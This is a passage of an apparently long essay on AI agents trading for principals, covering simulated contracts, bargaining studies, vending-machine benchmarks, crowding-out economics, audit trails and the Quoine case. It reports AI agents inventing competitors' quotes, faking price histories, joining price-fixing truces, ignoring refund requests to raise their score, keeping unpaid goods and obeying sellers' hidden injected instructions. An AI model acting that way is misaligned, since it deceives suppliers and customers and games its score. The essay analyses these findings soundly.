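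The story around the contract seems to matter too. The researchers retold one of the most uncertain versions as a hotel-cleaning contract, with every sum 100 times larger, and as an AI-hosting contract, with every sum 1,000 times larger. The structure of the game stayed the same. These are the rates of first breach, averaged over both roles and all three benchmark partners:

| Model | Catering | Hotel cleaning | AI hosting |
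|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% | 44% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58% | 63% | 70% |

Claude Opus 5 broke its promises much more often when trading computing power than when trading soup. A program that only maximized its payoff would behave the same way in all three columns, so either the setting or the larger sums appear to have changed what Claude treated as acceptable.

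### The better agent gets the better price

Hard bargaining is easier to study, because researchers don't have to decide whether it is a breach. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had agents haggle over real cars, electronics and houses. Both agents had the retail price. The buyer's agent also had a budget, and the seller's agent also had the wholesale cost. Of the nine models tested, all from April 2025 or earlier, OpenAI's o3 was the best bargainer overall and GPT-3.5 was the worst.

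In the study, buyers using a weaker model against DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, paid 1% to 2% more than buyers who also used DeepSeek-R1. Sellers using a weaker model against DeepSeek-R1 received 7% to 14% less than sellers who also used it. On a $1,000 job, the side with the weaker model would lose about $11 to $141.

Some agents also made mistakes that hurt their own principals. The smallest of the nine models, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded the buyer's budget about 12% of the time and sold below cost about 8% of the time. The best models did each less than 1% of the time. Several buyers with a budget 20% above the retail price revealed it when sellers asked, despite instructions to keep it private. The sellers then raised their price, and the buyers paid more than retail. Other buyers kept haggling until the 30-round limit, long after the seller had named its lowest price.

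Even capable buyers tended to settle early when they had plenty to spend. Average discounts varied by nearly nine percentage points across budget levels. A principal who would pay $1,400 for a clean dataset may do better by telling its agent that the limit is $1,000.

Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Microsoft released in November 2025, revealed other weaknesses. Agents acting for customers strongly favored the first offer they received, which gave fast sellers a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better ones. When dishonest sellers hid instructions in their messages, some models, including GPT-4o from 2024, sent those sellers all the payments. Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, resisted every attack. A seller that competes by answering first or hijacking the buyer's agent has little reason to clean data carefully.

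Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in December 2025 where AI agents traded real goods for 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee's agent had $100 to spend. The agents bargained with each other in natural language without checking back with the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

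Anthropic secretly ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, including the one that counted, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then its frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead.

Opus sellers received $2.68 more on average for the same item than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences are substantial because the median price was $12. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus also completed about two more deals than people with Haiku.

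People who got worse deals mostly didn't notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance.

Asking for an aggressive negotiator made no significant difference once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of people who did so. Together with the ContractSim results, this suggests that a line in the prompt can more easily change whether an agent keeps its promises than how well it bargains.

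The setting was unusually friendly. The participants were coworkers who had volunteered, some asked their agents to be nice, and Anthropic notes that it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial. People, not agents, handed over the goods in person. The experiment is good evidence about unequal bargaining, but it gave the agents almost no opportunity to cheat on a deal they had made.

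### A year of selling drinks

Agents had far more opportunity in Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs. Each model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, and its score is its final bank balance, according to *Vending-Bench 2*. In a competitive version called Arena, several models run machines at the same location.

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed on a simulated tourist street in San Francisco. They could email one another under human names and write to management, which acknowledged every report but never intervened. *Claude Opus 5 Became "Ruthless" Running a Vending Machine* (Sizov, 2026), a report in Ukrainian, describes an episode in which all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum selling price of $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 after the others agreed.

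Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. It accused GPT-5.6 Sol of manipulation but declined to report it, reasoning that undercutting was competition, not fraud. When Claude Opus 5 then matched the $2.14 price, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to management and asked for a fine or disqualification.

Such a truce is a clear promise to overcharge customers, so breaking it helps them, here by one cent. Lying to a supplier has no such excuse. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes to get lower prices from suppliers. It also broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. At one point it recognized that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, but it later moved towards similar arrangements.

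Anthropic's models did not simply become more or less honest over the year. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported in May that it could find no deception by that model. Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that deception had returned. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), from September 24, found a different mixture again:

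| Model | Report | Honesty towards suppliers | Price agreements with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | No deception found | Some, but fewer than earlier models |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Invented a lower quote from a competitor | Proposed them |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Invented competitors' quotes | Proposed or joined them, then broke 11 truces |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Faked price histories and misled suppliers about agreed terms | None |

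The other two models in the September round also avoided price agreements but deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, which broke one of the clearest terms a sale can have. Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments from the suppliers that sent them.

Dishonesty did not consistently bring higher profits. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four Arena games in September, and Claude Opus 4.8 had earned less than its more deceptive predecessors. But Claude Opus 5.5 also deceived suppliers, and it averaged $9,235 when running a machine alone, less than Claude Opus 5's $11,182.

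### Human norms, or permission to maximize?

These results support two explanations. One is that models absorb norms of fair dealing from human writing and follow them unless told otherwise. The final payment in ContractSim is a good test of this, because a customer gains nothing by paying after its last delivery. As the customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 162 of the 180 games. Claude Opus 5 did so in only 49, although its prompt told it only to maximize its own utility. In the hidden-effort games, agents that were not told to be selfish or generous also usually honored agreements that nobody could check.

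On the other account, optimizing for the principal removes those norms. A model learns to satisfy whatever determines its score, even when that defeats the purpose, like the boat that collected points and never finished the race. In the July 2026 round of Vending-Bench, refunds lowered the bank balance, which was the score, and refusing them carried no penalty. Claude Opus 5 refunded its customers $8.54 across six Arena runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. TechRepublic reports that in one run Claude Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring emails about refunds would save money and had no clear penalty.

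This is also the best example here of exploiting an unclear obligation. Anyone running a real vending machine would know that a customer who paid for a drink and didn't get one is owed a refund.

Most plausibly, the norms are present but weak, and many models treat "maximize profit" as permission to ignore them. If training had erased the norms, a single sentence could hardly have cut breaches so sharply. But the Sherman Act episode shows that a model that has learned a norm may still not follow it. The swings between successive Claude models suggest that the strength of the norms depends on the developer's training choices, so optimization doesn't have to remove them.

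An agent that is fair while its business is profitable might not stay fair when the business is failing. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which businesses run by agents often went bankrupt. The need to recover losses could change which tools the agents chose, and the available ways to recover were often harmful, including dealings on the dark web.

All of this evidence except Project Deal comes from simulations, and an agent may treat deceit in a simulated business much as people treat bluffing in poker. Its conduct could be better when real people stand to lose money, or worse, since a real principal can apply more pressure than a test prompt.

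The decisive sentence is in the seller's prompt, where the buyer can't see it. A buyer who pays $1,000 in advance needs a better than two-thirds chance of careful work. As caterers with a cooperative partner, Gemini 3.6 Flash avoided breaking the contract first in 84% of games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 71% and Claude Opus 5 in 58%. With the added sentence, the rates were about 87% or higher. If these rates carried over to data cleaning, which nobody has tested, prepaying Claude Opus 5 would be worthwhile only with the added sentence. A proof of inference that covers the prompt could show the buyer that the sentence is there, but the seller would still have a reason to leave it out whenever buyers don't ask.

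### What loyalty permits

An agent owes its principal loyalty, and one that told the other side everything would serve its principal badly. If the seller's agent announced that it would accept $600, the buyer would offer $600. Lawyers face a similar problem when they negotiate for clients. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid them to make false statements of material fact to the other side. But under the official commentary, estimates of value and claims about what a client will accept ordinarily don't count as statements of fact, because everyone understands them as part of bargaining.

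By that standard, the seller's agent is allowed to claim that it can't go below $1,000, because the buyer's agent expects such claims and can test them by walking away. The seller's agent is not allowed to invent a $1,200 offer from another customer, because the buyer has no way to test that claim and may reasonably act on it. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 violated this standard when they invented quotes, as did Claude Opus 5.5 when it made up price histories.

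Silence is harder to judge. According to the same commentary, lawyers generally have no duty to volunteer relevant facts to the other side, but an omission can amount to a false statement. Suppose the seller's agent knows that its model can't correct most of the addresses in the file, so $600 of work will produce a file worth only $500 to the buyer. If the agent keeps quiet and charges $1,000, the seller gains $400 and the buyer loses $500. If it speaks up, there is rightly no deal at any price. A principal equally likely to be the buyer or the seller would lose an average of $50 per such trade under a rule that allowed silence.

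If the flaw is smaller and leaves the file worth $800, the job is still worth doing. If the agent stays silent, the seller gains $400 and the buyer loses $200. If it reveals the flaw and they agree on $700, each gains $100. The joint gain is $200 in both cases, so silence only moves money from the buyer to the seller, as hard bargaining does. The damage comes later, when buyers who have learned to expect silence pay for inspections or refuse to trade.

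In ContractSim, agents that kept their promises earned less, which gives some support to the argument that agents should be ruthless because honest ones lose to dishonest rivals. But its games are one-off, so they leave out the suppliers who stop answering and the customers who go elsewhere after discovering a lie.

The argument also assumes that principals want every dollar they can get. One participant in Anthropic's market told Claude that the other traders were coworkers and that being seen as nice mattered more than haggling. An agent that lied to earn this person another $3 would have been disloyal.

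Agents also sometimes say false things without trying to gain from them. An agent in the same market, while arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, said it had replied slowly because it was busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. The lie benefited nobody, but a buyer who caught a seller's agent inventing such a story would have good reason to doubt its account of how it had cleaned the data.

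Developers could train agents to bluff about their limits but never to invent facts or conceal a flaw that would end the deal. Principals could ask for the same thing in one sentence, but many currently don't. When a principal asks only for the lowest price, the agent can lie to the supplier to get it, and the principal benefits from a lie they would never tell themselves.

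## Does policing a bargain weaken honest motives?

Traders use escrow, stakes and audits to make honesty more profitable than cheating. Some economists worry that people who are always checked lose the habit of being honest when nobody checks. If so, policing the parts of a trade that a contract can cover will make behavior worse in the parts it can't.

### A moral inheritance

The economist Fred Hirsch gave the broadest version of this worry in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). A market needs people who tell the truth, keep their word and accept obligations. Hirsch thought that people had learned to do so in older, more religious and more closely knit societies. In his view, people learn from buying and selling to pursue private gain instead, while commercial life weakens religious belief and makes dealings more anonymous. Each generation of traders therefore uses up some of its moral inheritance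 without replacing it. As Daly explains in *Depletion of Moral Capital as a Limit to Growth*, Hirsch objected to the unspoken assumption that this morality was an inexhaustible natural resource.

Hirsch also warned, more narrowly, that relying heavily on money rewards weakens the sanctions people impose on themselves, so they come to respond only to a specific reward. *The Continuing Relevance of Fred Hirsch's Insights on Markets and Morality* (Rodrigues and Carvalho, 2005) connects this warning with later research on "crowding out", in which paying people for something they already did willingly can make them do less of it. In the data-cleaning job, a seller who earns a bonus for each duplicate removed might stop correcting addresses, which earn no bonus.

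Rodrigues and Carvalho also find an inconsistency in Hirsch's argument. He criticized Kenneth Arrow for treating altruism as a stock that runs down, when it may partly reinforce itself, yet he treats the morality people inherited from before capitalism as a stock that can only shrink. They add that people hurt by markets have often responded with protective laws and associations, so some moral effort comes from inside the market.

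### Commerce as a teacher

Many eighteenth-century writers believed, contrary to Hirsch, that commerce improves conduct. Hirschman (1982), in *Rival Interpretations of Market Society*, quotes Montesquieu's claim that wherever there is commerce, manners are gentle. A handbook for merchants, first published in 1704 and reprinted for some 80 years, argued that a merchant has to be honest to succeed and avoids scandal for fear of losing credit. It acknowledged that some of this good conduct might be only for show.

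Hirschman found that the two traditions had almost never answered each other, and thought both were probably right. Regular trading builds trust and empathy but also spreads calculation into the rest of life. The moral basis of a market society is then "constantly depleted and replenished at the same time", and the question is which happens faster.

He also explained why economists who favored markets rarely argued that commerce improves people. In the textbook market, anonymous buyers and sellers with perfect information trade at a going price and never need to know each other. Real markets fall short of this, so people have to bargain, complain and make allowances, and they form ties by doing so. Agents that pay ten cents for a data feed come close to the textbook case, so their dealings may do little to replenish honest motives.

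The best-known evidence linking commerce to fairness comes from experiments by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues in 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Offers tended to be higher in societies where people bought and sold more, and in those where they depended more on working together.

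A second round of experiments, published in 2010, measured market exposure by the percentage of their food that households bought. Offers again rose with exposure. The statistical model predicted that ultimatum offers would be about 20 percentage points higher in a society that bought all its food and followed a world religion than in one that bought none and had a local religion. Market exposure accounts for only part of that difference.

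These results don't establish that trade makes people fair. Fifteen societies is a small sample, and societies that were already fair-minded may have found it easier to trade. In the first round, a person's own market dealings didn't consistently predict their offers, which suggests that people were following a norm of their society rather than a lesson from their own experience. Hirsch could also reply that markets take generations to wear down inherited morals, and that foragers who have just begun to sell their catch haven't been trading long enough for that to happen.

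### A fine for late parents

Experiments on penalties test the narrower argument more directly. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centers closed at four in the afternoon, but some parents came late and a teacher had to stay with their children. In the fifth week, six randomly chosen centers introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child whose parents came ten or more minutes late. They dropped it at the start of the seventeenth week. These are the average numbers of late pickups per center per week:

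| Period | Six centers with the fine | Four centers without |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| During the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Many people have read this as crowding out. On this reading, parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting now felt that they were paying for a service, and the guilt didn't return when they no longer had to pay.

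Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that doesn't involve guilt. The parents' contract was incomplete because it gave the closing time but did not mention lateness. A parent who came late too often might have feared something serious, such as losing the child's place. Parents took the fine to mean that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen, and they still believed this after the fine ended.

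This explanation doesn't depend on conscience, so it could apply to software too. Suppose the buyer pays for data cleaning in advance, and the contract sets no penalty for careless work. The seller's agent estimates a 10% chance that carelessness will lead to trouble costing $6,000, perhaps a lawsuit or a ban. The expected loss of $600 is more than the $500 that carelessness saves, so the agent works carefully. The buyer then adds a $1,000 penalty. If the agent concludes that nothing worse can happen, its expected loss drops to $100, which is less than the $500 saving, so it works carelessly. A penalty that is too small can therefore do more harm than having none.

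*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005), a follow-up, found the same pattern in ten centers over 18 weeks. This time the managers agreed to let the economist Ariel Rubinstein telephone them to check. Lateness rose most in families that had often been late before the fine. This fits the idea that the fine gave habitual latecomers permission to be late better than the idea that it corrupted punctual parents.

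Later work casts doubt on how general the effect is. In 2020, researchers described the day-care situation to people in online surveys and asked what they would do. Fines reduced the lateness people reported, and it returned to its earlier level when the fines ended, with little sign of crowding out. People may act differently when a real child is waiting. But Chen, Fonseca and Grimshaw (2021), in *When a Nudge Is (Not) Enough*, studied real punctuality in one experiment and a many-player Prisoner's Dilemma in another, and incentives improved behavior in both. A large enough fine would surely have made parents at the Haifa centers arrive by four o'clock, as Gneezy and Rustichini suggest.

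### Setting a minimum

Some of Macaulay's businessmen thought that a partner who insisted on a detailed contract would get only what the contract required. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested a similar idea in the laboratory. One participant, the worker, had 120 points and could give any number of them to another, the employer, who received double. Before the worker chose, the employer could either set a minimum or leave the choice free. Most workers gave less when the employer set a minimum. With a minimum of 10 points, they gave an average of 17.5, compared with 23 without one. Most of those who reacted badly to the minimum said they took it as a sign of distrust.

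A minimum also forces the least generous workers to give more, so whether it benefits the employer depends on how high it is and how many such workers there are. In 2012, Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated two versions of the experiment with 476 students. They found the hidden cost again, but it was usually too small to make control a mistake.

The drop appeared again in another laboratory experiment with informal agreements, but it disappeared when the minimum applied to both sides. This is encouraging for escrow, which ties up the buyer's money and also tests the seller's work. A seller has less reason to feel insulted by a rule that also restricts the buyer.

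### Do AI agents resent being policed?

Language models learned from human writing, so an AI agent might imitate people who do less when someone checks up on them. Two experiments are relevant, though neither was designed to test this.

In Huang and colleagues' hidden-effort games, agents not told to be selfish or generous did about as well under enforced code as under an unenforced agreement in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but did worse under enforced code in the Stag Hunt. Enforcement may have weakened their willingness to cooperate in the Stag Hunt, or the code may have been badly drafted. Enforcement helped selfish agents in both games. In CT-Bench, binding contracts barely changed how often agents broke their other promises.

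So far, there is little sign that policing an AI agent makes it less honest elsewhere, but the same may not be true of the people who instruct it.

### Letting a machine do the cheating

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied how honest people are when a machine acts for them (*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, *Nature*). They asked 597 participants to roll a die ten times in private and report the results. Each roll earned the reported number in cents, so anyone could cheat without risk by reporting sixes.

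Some participants reported their own rolls. The rest had a machine do it, and the experimenters varied how they instructed it:

| How the participant made the reports | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | about 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | about 75% |
| Chose a set of example reports to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

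A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were nearly the same. Köbis and colleagues argue that people cheat more when they can avoid spelling out the dishonest act. Someone who turns a dial towards profit only expresses a wish and leaves the machine to work out how to meet it, whereas someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has plainly ordered a lie.

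The researchers then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, both for a human agent and for a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for humans and those for the model. When the task was to report income subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross, participants intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income and humans 85.0%.

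The behavior of human and machine agents differed much more than the instructions they received. Across the two tasks, humans carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. In the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such requests and Llama 3.3 with 79%. In the tax task, the models complied with about 60%. Reminding the models that dishonesty violates fairness reduced cheating somewhat. An explicit ban on misreporting the die, added to the end of the principal's own instructions, reduced it most.

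The sums were tiny, at most 60 cents for ten rolls, and developers have since replaced all four models, but the findings about people should last longer. Telling a purchasing agent to "maximize profit" is like turning the experiment's dial all the way, and the principal doesn't have to picture the supplier who never receives the final payment. A marketplace could counter this by requiring principals to answer a direct question, such as whether the agent may withhold money it owes. In the die-roll experiment, honesty was five times as common when people had to write out the rule as when they used the dial.

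### Agents don't wear out, but principals replace them

Hirsch described a habit that weakens with use. A language model's dispositions come mostly from training, which fixes its numerical weights, and from the instructions it receives for the job. Serving customers doesn't change the weights, so the model has the same dispositions at its millionth sale as at its first, unless someone retrains it, edits its prompt or lets it carry notes from one job to the next.

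A market can lose its honest agents anyway, without any agent becoming less careful, if their principals switch to more profitable ones. In the job with ambiguous duplicates, suppose that 90% of sellers use agents that spend $100 to trace the duplicates, while the rest use agents that guess. Buyers can't tell the difference and pay everyone $1,000. An agent that traces earns its principal $300 a job, and one that guesses earns $400. If each kind's share of the market grows in proportion to its profit, tracing agents will make up less than half of the market after eight rounds and less than a third after eleven. By then the average file is worth less than $1,000, and buyers stop paying that price.

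Some evidence suggests that people would choose this way. In a supplementary experiment, Köbis and colleagues let principals pick an agent after seeing each agent's past die-roll reports. Principals preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. In the simulated catering contracts, the customer that broke its promises most often ended with about 6% more than one that broke them only in response to a breach.

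If customers compare agents by how much money they bring in, developers have a reason to train tougher bargainers. A developer might also do this unintentionally. If it trains the next version on records of past deals and rewards the most profitable ones, it will also teach that version any deception that worked. Such training is the only way that use could make a model less honest.

There is little public evidence about how developers respond to this pressure, so its strength is a guess. The people in Anthropic's office market mostly failed to notice when a weaker model had got them worse deals. Customers who can't see a difference won't pay for it, but a company making 10,000 purchases a month could easily measure it. Some principals also don't want a ruthless agent, and about 74% of participants in Köbis and colleagues' language experiments said they would rather do the task themselves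 next time.

Policing can relieve the pressure to replace honest agents. In the CoopEval simulations, cooperative models died out when nothing supported cooperation but won out under binding contracts. Where a contract catches cheating, an honest agent earns its principal no less than a cheating one would, so neither the principal nor the developer gains by replacing it. This reverses Hirsch's argument, but only for the part of a trade that the contract covers. Where the contract has gaps, the agent that traces duplicates still earns $100 less.

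### Can trust grow out of checking?

Defenders of policing can also reply to Hirsch that strangers who can't trust each other may never deal, and so never find out whether trust was possible. Escrow lets them start dealing, and after enough good experiences they may come to rely on each other in matters that no contract covers. Cohen describes a similar change in firms that calculate at first and later come to trust each other.

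Surveys of firms offer some support. In 2002, Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger reported that companies with more detailed contracts for outsourced computing services also tended to have closer, more cooperative relationships with their suppliers. Their survey can't show which came first, since firms may write more detailed contracts for the relationships they value most.

Laboratory experiments that Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan published the same year point the other way. Binding contracts made people cooperate, but their partners attributed this to the contract and learned little about each other's character. People who cooperated under an unenforceable contract earned more trust.

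The same reasoning applies to an unemotional buyer. Suppose half of all sellers would be careful even if nobody checked, and a seller completes 20 jobs under a stake large enough to make careful work profitable. A selfish seller would also have worked carefully, so the buyer's estimate of the chance that this seller is honest stays at 50%. That is below the two-thirds the buyer needs before paying in advance.

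Now suppose the seller could have cheated on a job without penalty, and the buyer happens to find out later that it didn't. If selfish sellers cheat on half of such jobs, one honest job raises the chance that the seller is honest from 50% to 67%, and a second raises it to 80%. A buyer who hopes to rely on a seller later should leave some small jobs unpoliced from the start and quietly check them afterwards. A patient cheat can still pass this test by behaving well on small jobs until a large one comes along.

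Between people, this kind of evidence builds up over years because a person's character changes slowly. But an AI seller's principal can swap the model or delete a line of its prompt before the next job, so the buyer has mainly learned how this principal chooses and instructs its agents. That is a human habit, and it could still weaken after years of easy profit from an agent that follows instructions.

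## Audit trails, courts and liability

Principals have a reason to choose and instruct their agents carefully if they may have to pay for what those agents do. Courts and arbitrators can make a principal pay, but they need evidence, and two agents that finish a deal in seconds may leave very little.

### What the record has to hold

An audit trail should let someone who wasn't there reconstruct the deal. For the data-cleaning job, it would need at least:

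- **The mandate.** What each principal allowed its agent to do, and when.
- **The offers.** Every proposal and factual claim, and the final terms.
- **The model version.** Which model each agent ran on, with its instructions and tools.
- **The actions.** Each record the seller's agent changed, each source it consulted and each payment.
- **The outcome.** The delivered file, the evaluator's decision and any complaint.

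Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's guide for merchants and payment companies, warns that a voice prompt or a ticked box is not enough, because the record has to establish what the customer reviewed and authorized, when, and under what conditions. The guide also recommends stating how much discretion the agent has over anything the customer didn't specify. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that a merchant can bear the loss on a disputed card payment if it can't show that the purchase was properly authorized.

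An audit trail has to include the model's outputs as well as its inputs, because a language model may respond differently to the same input if someone runs it again. But sharing the full trail would reveal the buyer's customer data and the lowest price the seller would accept. Each side can instead keep its log private, publish only a hash of it, and show the relevant parts to an agreed auditor or arbitrator in a dispute. The contract can provide that a missing log counts against whoever should have kept it.

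### Unaltered, complete and true

Engineers make a log hard to alter by putting a hash of each entry into the next one. Anyone who changes entry 40 then has to change every later entry too. The owner could still rewrite the whole log, so they should regularly give the latest hash to someone else or post it on a public ledger.

Such a log can still be incomplete. If the seller's agent skips the address checks and records nothing about them, every hash will still match. The two agents can number and sign their messages during the negotiation, so each has proof of what the other sent, but no second party records the seller's work inside its own system.

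A complete log can also be false, because the agent can write "address confirmed by telephone" without calling anyone. A telephone company's record of the call would be better evidence, because the company gains nothing from the job. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a draft protocol for disputes between agents, likewise distinguishes valid cryptographic proof from satisfactory performance of the contract.

Even so, a good log can reveal some effort that was previously hidden. In the job with ambiguous duplicates, the seller had no reason to spend $100 on tracing records, because nobody could tell whether it had. If the tracing requires queries to the buyer's order system, that system can record them. The seller's agent could run the queries and ignore the answers, but by then it would have spent most of the $100 and would gain little by guessing.

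### A log that nobody reads

Under ordinary contract law, a seller that breaks its contract owes the buyer enough money to leave the buyer as well off as if the seller had performed. A careless file is worth $200 and a careful one $1,400, so the damages are $1,200. Carelessness saves the seller $500, so the threat of damages makes care worthwhile only if the chance of having to pay is at least 500/1,200, or about 42%.

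A careless seller pays damages only if an auditor examines the job and finds the breach, and the buyer then collects. Suppose an auditor examines 10% of jobs and finds the breach in 80% of the careless ones it examines, and the buyer collects in half of those cases. The seller then has a 4% chance of paying the $1,200 in damages, so its expected damages are $48. Even if the auditor examined every job, they would be only $480.

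A penalty of $12,500 would make up for the 4% chance, but American courts generally refuse to enforce agreed damages that are far out of proportion to the loss. Large stakes may face the same problem. A seller that forfeits $49,000 over a $1,000 job could sue to get it back, although with a smart contract it is at least the seller who has to sue.

### What the law adds to the written terms

Courts hold parties to more than the written terms of a contract. English law, for example, adds an implied term to a business's contract for services, requiring reasonable care and skill. American law requires good faith and fair dealing in performing every contract. According to the standard summary of American contract law, a party can breach this duty by evading the spirit of the bargain or by slacking off, even if it believes its conduct is justified. *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of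 Agentic Commerce* (Fisher and McCormack, 2026) traces the idea to the Roman principle of *bona fides*, which required honest dealing beyond the literal terms more than 2,000 years ago.

These duties address gaps in a contract. If the contract requires only that the seller "remove duplicates", a court can ask whether a reasonably careful seller would have traced the records first. But the buyer still has to prove what the seller did, and an implied term can't contradict an express one.

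Courts can also refuse to enforce a bargain. The doctrine of mistake may release a party that was wrong about a fundamental term if the other side knew of the error. Unconscionability covers some cases in which one side exploits the other's weakness. Singapore's courts generally require a serious infirmity, such as poverty combined with ignorance, so the doctrine probably wouldn't help a company whose agent just bargains badly.

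### Two programs and a price 250 times too high

*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal in 2020, is a leading case on automated trades that go wrong. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was its main dealer, placing about 98% of the standing offers. On April 13, 2017, it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges, so the program stopped placing new offers. Nobody noticed because the alert for this failure was off.

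By April 19 few offers were left. Quoine's platform calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best available price. Soon the cheapest remaining offers came from B2C2, a trading firm. B2C2's program normally worked out its prices from other offers on the platform. When it found too few, it used a fallback price that its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set in advance. The fallback price was 10 bitcoin for one ether, while the market price was about 0.04.

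B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin, for about 3,093 bitcoin in 13 trades. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine first argued that the contract contained an implied right to reverse trades at abnormal prices after a technical failure. The courts disagreed because Quoine's terms described a filled order as irreversible, and a warning on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value" had not become part of the contract.

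Quoine then argued mistake, and lost by four judges to one. The majority held that the customers had been wrong about how the platform would operate, not about a term of their contracts with B2C2. They also found that B2C2 hadn't known of any mistake. Because both sides' programs were deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, the majority looked to the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen, from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to take advantage of it.

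They concluded that he did not. Boonen had already lowered the fallback price twice, and had chosen it mainly to keep the software running in an empty market. He thought such trades unlikely and hadn't considered in any detail how they might come about. Quoine had therefore broken its contract by reversing the trades. The trial judge had declined to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin, whose price had risen sharply, and had left damages for a later hearing.

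The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would instead have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances could have seen the trades as anything but a fundamental error. B2C2 had emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown" at 6:15 on the morning after the trades, so it had recognized the error as soon as a person looked. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote. The majority replied that the parties had chosen to let their programs deal without a final human check, and that a court shouldn't add one afterwards.

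The majority's rule makes contracts more certain, but it can favor a programmer who gives little thought to how an absurd trade might arise. The words "should have known" limit this advantage, as does the court's view that deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowledge.

### Undoing a trade

Reversal is simple only while both sides still have what they exchanged. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had resold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Reversing the DAO theft required the agreement of most of the Ethereum network.

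Traders can set the rules for reversal beforehand. Two principals might agree that either can cancel a trade within an hour if its price is more than 50% away from a published reference price, and that neither agent will resell the goods during that hour. American stock exchanges have comparable rules, and after the crash of May 2010 they canceled trades at prices more than 60% away from earlier ones. But a refund can't fully reverse the data-cleaning job, because the seller has already seen the customer list.

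### When a language model makes the deal

In *Quoine*, Boonen's program could do only what he had written. It is much harder to say whose knowledge counts when the program is a language model, a question that *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* raises about the case.

Suppose the buyer's agent adds an extra zero and offers $10,000 for a $1,000 job. The seller's agent writes in its reasoning log, "This is probably an error, so I should accept quickly", and accepts. Neither the developer who trained the model nor the seller's principal, who wrote "maximize profit" in the prompt weeks ago, knows about the trade. If only their knowledge counts, nobody knew of the mistake, and the buyer may owe $10,000.

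A court could instead treat the agent's logged reasoning as its principal's knowledge. That would catch this seller, but it would give others a reason to use agents that don't log their reasoning. Mance's test avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the log. Any reasonable trader would have suspected a price ten times too high.

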